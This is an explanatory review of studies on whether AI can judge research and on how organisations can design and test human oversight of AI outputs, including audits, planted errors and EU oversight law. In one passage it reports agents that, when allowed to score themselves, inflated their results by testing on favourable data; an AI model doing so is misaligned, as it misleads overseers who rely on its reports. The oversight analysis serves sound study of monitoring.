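Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI can judge which research is worth doing. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In the test, an AI sees two proposals and has to say which one a researcher preferred. The test uses 92 pairs for which the researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart.

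The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's favourite 60% of the time. The other models scored within the range of guessing, the lowest at about 41%. Other researchers, who hadn't discussed the proposals with that researcher, agreed with the favourite an estimated 77% of the time.

The labels are opinions, so "accuracy" here means agreement with a particular researcher. A rough calculation shows how much that matters. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and researchers spot it independently with the same probability, *p*. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

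agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If agreement is 77%, *p*, the chance that a label is right, is about 87%, so a perfect judge would score only 87% on the test. An AI that scores 60% would be right about 64% of the time. Noise in the labels therefore explains very little of the gap, unless the researchers share a mistaken view that the AI doesn't. No one has carried out the proposals to find out whether they do.

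Before discussion and without selecting for confidence, other researchers shared a given researcher's preference only 53% of the time. The 77% figure describes only the cases where people were surest. On an ordinary pair of proposals, a single expert may be little better than a coin toss at predicting another expert's view. In the recorded discussions, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about what would happen, such as how well a technique would generalise. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and 17% from one researcher misreading the proposal.

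Swapping the order of two proposals shifted the models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding that question raised accuracy by 17 points, though this was tested on only 18 pairs.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* suspected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote relatively little and couldn't search the web. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. But with 92 pairs, someone who guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the ranking of models within that range is weak evidence of which is better.

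### Choosing the next experiment

AI does far better when it can test its ideas. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets eight open-ended problems from AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model. The AI under test describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same for every AI tested, runs the experiment and reports a score, and the AI then decides what to try next. The run ends after 40 hours of use on one H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours in total.

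Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and used the best attempt on each as the standard. They measured how much computing each side needed:

compute multiplier = computing the expert needed ÷ computing the AI needed for the same score

The multiplier is 2 if the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the AI reached in 20. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

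The interval is wide because results varied greatly between problems. The standard was the best of about three people, which is demanding but not the best the field could produce. Still, this is a clear case of AI outperforming experts at something most scientists would call judgment.

| | TASTE | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI decides | Which of two projects is better | Which experiment to run next |
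| Feedback before the final answer | None | A score after each experiment |
| What counts as right | A researcher's preference | A measured result |
| Best AI | 60%, against an estimated 77% for people | 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts |

In TasteVal, a bad guess takes a few hours of computing, and the score then shows that it was bad. An AI can therefore do well without much foresight by working quickly through sensible ideas. In TASTE, the AI has only one chance and gets no feedback about what would have happened.

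Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much feedback matters by hiding the scores on four of the problems. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts used for comparison could still see their scores, so the test understates how the models would do against experts who couldn't. Feedback probably accounts for part of the difference between TasteVal and TASTE. The rest could come from the kind of decision, or from TASTE's use of opinions as answers.

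The models also handled results less carefully than the best experts did. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores, so an improvement may be luck. The strongest experts measured this variation first and ignored any smaller gains, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. TasteVal limits the effect of this by scoring the final answer on fresh data, but in ordinary research, failing to repeat experiments could lead to the publication of a false finding.

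None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a new idea. The models mostly tuned known methods or combined them. But the human experts' solutions fell into the same categories, and none was counted as an invention, so this result doesn't show a difference between people and AI on problems of this size.

Other recent tests fit the same pattern. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten faults in AI models, such as deception, that public tests can measure. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

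AI has been less impressive at choosing research questions. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* found that small changes to a test's setup can produce very different verdicts from the same kind of AI judge.

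This evidence gives some support to frmsaul's division. But the dividing line seems to depend on whether results come back soon enough to correct the judge, so it will move whenever someone finds a way to measure another part of research. Where no results come back, people's judgment has hardly been tested either.

### One scientist and a team of agents

Most research falls between these extremes, producing results that need interpreting. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) records how one scientist and a team of AI agents shared such work. They used an X-ray beam at Brookhaven National Laboratory to map how tiny rods pack together in a thin film. A lead agent took the scientist's instructions and passed tasks to other agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and visualised the results.

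Over three sessions, the scientist wrote less than 1% of the text but proposed about a fifth of the ideas. The scientist also made slightly more than half of the decisions in which one party decided what to do with another's idea.

The scientist and the agents often caught different kinds of errors. In one case, the scientist asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed that the setting was right. The scientist then saw on the map that the points were still on a 0.05 mm grid, and another agent found and fixed the fault in the code. The scientist also noticed that measurements were drifting toward the wrong kind of packing, and that the analysis was fitting peaks where the data had none.

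The agents also caught the scientist's slips, such as the wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten. They were good at tracing problems through code and logs, while the scientist was good at noticing when a result made no physical sense. In 59% to 68% of corrections, more than one participant was involved in making, catching or fixing the error.

In the first and third sessions, the scientist caught errors made by others about as often as the lead agent did. The scientist's catches made up 18% of all corrections in both sessions, and the lead agent's made up 18% in the first and 22% in the third. In the second session, the scientist's share was only 8%.

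This is promising, because complementarity requires people and AI to make different mistakes. But the study had no sessions in which the scientist or the agents worked alone, so it can't show that the team did better than either. It also counts only errors that somebody noticed, so it would miss any kind that both sides overlooked. The findings come from a single scientist, and an AI did most of the classifying, although human annotators and other models broadly confirmed the main patterns.

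Setting up an experiment like this used to take about six hours and typically needed three experts, who specialised in running the instrument, analysing data and choosing measurements. With the agents, one scientist did it in around two hours.

### When checking becomes the slow part

As AI speeds up some stages of research, testing and checking are likely to become the bottleneck, because faster experiments produce more results to check.

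AI may also propose ideas faster than anyone can test them. That isn't necessarily a problem if the best ideas still get tested, but it makes choosing among them more important, and AI did poorly at that kind of choice in TASTE.

Having AI check its own work is risky. Luthra and colleagues cite a study by Zhong and colleagues in which agents allowed to score themselves inflated their results, for instance by testing on a favourable part of the data. They also cite Luo and colleagues, who found that failures in AI-run research were often hard to detect from the finished paper but much easier to find with the code and full record of the work. A journal or laboratory that receives only the paper will therefore miss errors that it could have caught with the logs, however long its reviewers spend.

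## Designing and testing human oversight of AI

When AI produces answers faster than people can check them, an organisation has to decide which answers to show its reviewers, what else to show with them, and how to tell whether the reviewers are catching mistakes. The experiments on fact-checking and related work suggest an order for these decisions. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and some steps have much better evidence than others.

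### A procedure in nine steps

| Step | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Score the AI and people separately on the same cases | A team can look good while doing worse than the AI alone | Strong: across 106 experiments, teams on average did worse than the better of the two |
| 2. Find where people correct the AI | Routing can't add more than the AI errors that people would fix | Strong as arithmetic, but most gains so far come from facts people can look up |
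| 3. Automate the cases where the AI is more accurate than people | People often make a confident AI's answers worse | Moderate: two fact-checking studies each gained 1.6 points, while studies of other tasks gained little |
| 4. On uncertain cases, show sources and leave out the verdict | A wrong verdict draws people away from right answers | Moderate: several experiments found this harm, but practised raters gained almost nothing from evidence |
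| 5. Have people answer before they see advice, where AI errors do serious harm | People have their own answer to compare with the AI's | Mixed: this reduced over-reliance in one experiment, but clinicians benefited less from AI when they judged first |
| 6. Audit a random sample of confident AI answers | Otherwise nobody sees the errors among them | Strong on the need: over half of one fact-checker's errors were above its cut-off |
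| 7. Plant known errors | Real errors may be too rare, or too hard to identify, to show how well reviewers work | Good for measuring reviewers, weak for keeping them alert |
| 8. Track the correction rate | Overall accuracy can hold steady while people catch fewer errors | Moderate: corrections fell from 37% to 21% when people saw AI suggestions, but the comparison was observational |
| 9. Retest when the model or the raters change | The best division depends on both | Moderate: by one estimate, a stronger model made it costly to let people decide every case |

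A single pilot can cover steps 1 to 3. The organisation collects perhaps 1,000 cases, independently determines the right answers, and has people answer without seeing the AI's work. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the pilot will contain about 100 AI errors, enough to measure the correction rate to within about 10 percentage points. If people correct few of those errors, or the AI's confidence doesn't identify the ones they correct, routing isn't worth building, and the organisation would do better to use the hours for audits or look for a more accurate AI.

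After the pilot, people should still answer a small random share of cases before seeing any AI output, so the organisation can keep comparing assisted with unassisted work.

Planted errors should resemble the AI's real mistakes, so old cases that the AI got wrong are a good source. Reviewers should know that some errors are planted, but not which ones. Before publication, software has to remove any they miss.

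### Where to spend 100 hours of review

Suppose a company's AI labels 10,000 statements a week as true or false, and the company has 100 hours for review. At six minutes each, reviewers can check 1,000 statements. The example also assumes that:

- the AI has low confidence in 2,000 statements and is wrong on 30% of them (600 errors);
- it has high confidence in the other 8,000 and is wrong on 5% of them (400 errors);
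- reviewers fix 60% of the AI errors they see and wrongly change 10% of the right answers, whatever the AI's confidence;
- the reviewer's answer is final, and all mistakes are equally bad.

| What reviewers check | AI errors among the 1,000 | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 100 | 60 | 90 | −30 |
| Low-confidence statements only | 300 | 180 | 70 | +110 |
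| 800 low-confidence and 200 high-confidence | 250 | 150 | 75 | +75 |

Random review makes the results worse, because reviewers see nine right answers for every wrong one and spoil some of them. Letting reviewers overrule the AI helps only if its error rate on the cases they see is above a break-even point:

break-even error rate = share of right answers spoiled ÷ (share of right answers spoiled + share of errors fixed)

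The break-even point here is 10 ÷ (10 + 60), or about 14%. The low-confidence statements are well above it and the high-confidence ones are well below. If missing an error is five times as bad as spoiling a right answer, the break-even point falls to about 3%, and even the high-confidence statements become worth reviewing.

The mix fixes 30 fewer errors a week than checking only low-confidence statements, but it lets the company track errors among the other 8,000. If an update to the model raised the error rate there from 5% to 15%, a company that reviews only low-confidence statements would see none of the 800 added errors a week. In the audit of 200, reviewers would find about 18 errors instead of about 6, an increase far larger than chance would explain.

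In a normal week, audit reviewers would dispute about 25 of the 200 high-confidence answers and be right about only 6 of them. A more experienced colleague should therefore settle the disputes before anyone changes an answer. This takes extra time, but it prevents most of the damage from mistaken corrections and gives a usable count of errors.

The count will still be too low, because reviewers miss 40% of the errors. If they find 6 errors in 200 answers, the measured rate is 3%, and dividing by the 60% they catch gives the true rate of 5%. The company can estimate the catch rate by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers find. Even if that estimate is exactly right, the estimated error rate would have a margin of about 4 points either way after one week and just over 1 point after ten weeks.

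All this depends on the AI being wrong more often when it is less confident. If it were wrong on 10% of statements at every confidence level, all three plans would fix 60 errors and spoil 90 right answers. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the AI's confidence was about as uninformative as this on the deception questions.

### Law students reviewing debt cases

Courts in the United States issue many default judgments, which are rulings against people who don't respond to a lawsuit. Each year, the Superior Court of Los Angeles County sends up to 30,000 requests for these judgments in debt cases to staff for manual review. Its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each request and have more than a dozen legal requirements to check.

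In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded, and 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have had to correct before judgment.

They then built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it picks out relevant passages and tables from the case files. A program looks for each one in the original documents and discards any it can't find. The AI uses the rest to recommend "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with an explanation and links to the highlighted text.

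After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with or without the AI assistant as randomly assigned. Those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time per requirement. Averaged over the seven requirements, students alone were right about 88% of the time, the AI alone 93%, and students with the AI 94%. The difference between the AI alone and students with the AI could be due to chance, so most of the improvement came from having a good AI, and it is unclear whether the students improved on it.

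Fact-checkers who saw an AI's verdict and explanation often followed its mistakes, but these students caught most of the mistakes their AI made. The links probably helped, because confirming a quotation is quicker than finding it in about 55 pages. Their AI was also right far more often than the AI was on the uncertain claims in the fact-checking study. The students' accuracy rose most on requirements that meant searching several pages for a fact. It rose only from 90% to 91% when they judged whether the plaintiff had asked for more than the original complaint did.

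The AI assistant helped mainly by stopping students from rejecting valid cases. Of 11 case reviews with a defect that should have prevented judgment, students rejected 8 without the AI and 9 with it. They improved much more on inflated requests, catching 11 of 18 without the AI and 17 with it. These numbers are small, and missed defects are the errors that harm the people being sued.

The students also had advantages that court staff lack, including a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Without AI, they were much more willing to reject cases than the court was, so the effect at the court could be quite different. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court.

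### Experts and planted errors

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested whether experts notice when an AI that scores teaching videos is wrong. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. They knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had changed some of its scores by at least two points. The analysis covers 26 of these planted errors.

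The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, meaning they rated their agreement with the AI's score 1 or 2 out of 5. They also gave a 1 or 2 to 10% of the correct AI scores. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off, but only 29% of those that were two points off. Experts may catch a smaller share of the AI's own mistakes, because the researchers kept only planted errors that someone could verify from the video.

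Experts revised 21% of their scores after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their own score, but an expert whose first score was right should keep it when the AI's is wrong. The planted errors did little damage, since only 17% of the revisions that followed them, or about 11 of 312 scores, moved toward the error.

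That is probably because the experts had already committed to their own scores, which were the ones that counted. If the AI's score had stood unless a reviewer objected, more than half of the planted errors would have gone uncorrected. At these experts' catch rate, the company in the example would fix 132 of the 300 errors among its low-confidence statements instead of 180.

The AI sometimes corrected the experts, too. In a video on cell division, it flagged that the narrator placed DNA copying at the wrong stage, an error all 12 experts had missed. On the scores that the researchers did not alter, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's work. The gain shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.10 points when measured against reference scores that don't draw on the AI's comments. No group rescored the videos without AI, so some of the gain may come from taking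 a second look.

### Programmers and code that passes its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic tests in two, and passed the tests but had a hidden defect in the other two. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

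They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The next table shows how far they got in their checking.

| What participants did | Tasks with a hidden defect |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 71 |
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
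| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects in other ways. Nearly everyone checked something, so the main problem was that many checks could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

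A record that a reviewer opened a file, ran a test or clicked "approve" is therefore weak evidence of oversight. An organisation would learn more by asking reviewers what mistake they looked for and what result would have revealed it. Time is a better sign of oversight than confidence, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though they presumably spent some of the extra time on the repair.

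Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Practice could also explain the improvement. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This might mean that a planted error makes people careful only until the AI next gets something right, but the 1-of-11 figure comes from just six people.

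The defects also varied greatly in difficulty: 8% of participants fixed one, while 75% fixed another. An organisation that plants only easy errors could therefore overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, although each group had only six or seven people.

### What EU law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

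- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware that they may over-rely on its output (automation bias);
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from a system that identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can exempt police, border, migration and asylum uses if they consider this requirement disproportionate. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and generally keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

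These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before these dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way.

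Article 14 doesn't specify how many errors an overseer should catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains hard to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise automation bias. Awareness is a weak standard, because the video experts knew that the AI could be wrong and still missed more than half of the planted errors. The law doesn't require a measured correction rate, but it would be better evidence of compliance than a training certificate.

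### Whether a person who rarely corrects the AI adds anything

A reviewer who approves 99% of an AI's answers may be overseeing an excellent AI or may have stopped checking. Planting errors among the answers and counting how many the reviewer catches can show which is true. Some people would keep the reviewer even if the reviewer caught few of them, for reasons that have little to do with average accuracy.

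One reason is that someone who loses a job or a court case because of an AI's error should be able to hold a person responsible. But Dissanayake and colleagues argue that final approval is not enough to make someone meaningfully responsible, because people can approve work they don't understand well enough to judge. The manager who sets the cut-offs, reads the audits and can switch the system off can better answer for its errors than a reviewer with a few minutes per case.

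People also have to decide which values the system serves. Several judges in Los Angeles are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay in debt cases, and they can't make that decision from an accuracy score. Most such choices set a rule for many cases at once, so a person doesn't need to approve each case. The exceptions are cases with circumstances that nobody foresaw when setting the rule, and a reviewer can notice those only with enough time to read the file.

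A better reason to keep reviewers who rarely correct anything is that they can help resist manipulation, whether by outsiders or by the AI itself. A low correction rate in normal weeks is weak evidence of how useful a reviewer would be during an attack. However, a reviewer who sees only the AI's summary sees only the manipulated version. Reviewers therefore need independent access to the sources, and an organisation should test this protection by planting attacks as well as ordinary errors.

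The argument against nominal oversight is that it reassures people without protecting them. Readers may trust a fact-check more because it names a reviewer who barely looked at it, and managers who believe someone is checking may see less need for audits.

Removing the AI doesn't solve this problem. Worledge and colleagues drew a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment from before their assistant existed. The court had granted all of them, including six with defects that should have prevented judgment. A person had the authority to deny each request, but the review still failed to protect the people being sued.

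An AI's accuracy also affects what reviewers should be allowed to do. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, reviewers like those in the example would correct 6 errors in every 1,000 answers but replace 99 correct answers with wrong ones. They would do less harm if they could flag an answer for a second opinion, or stop the system when something looked badly wrong, but not change answers on their own.
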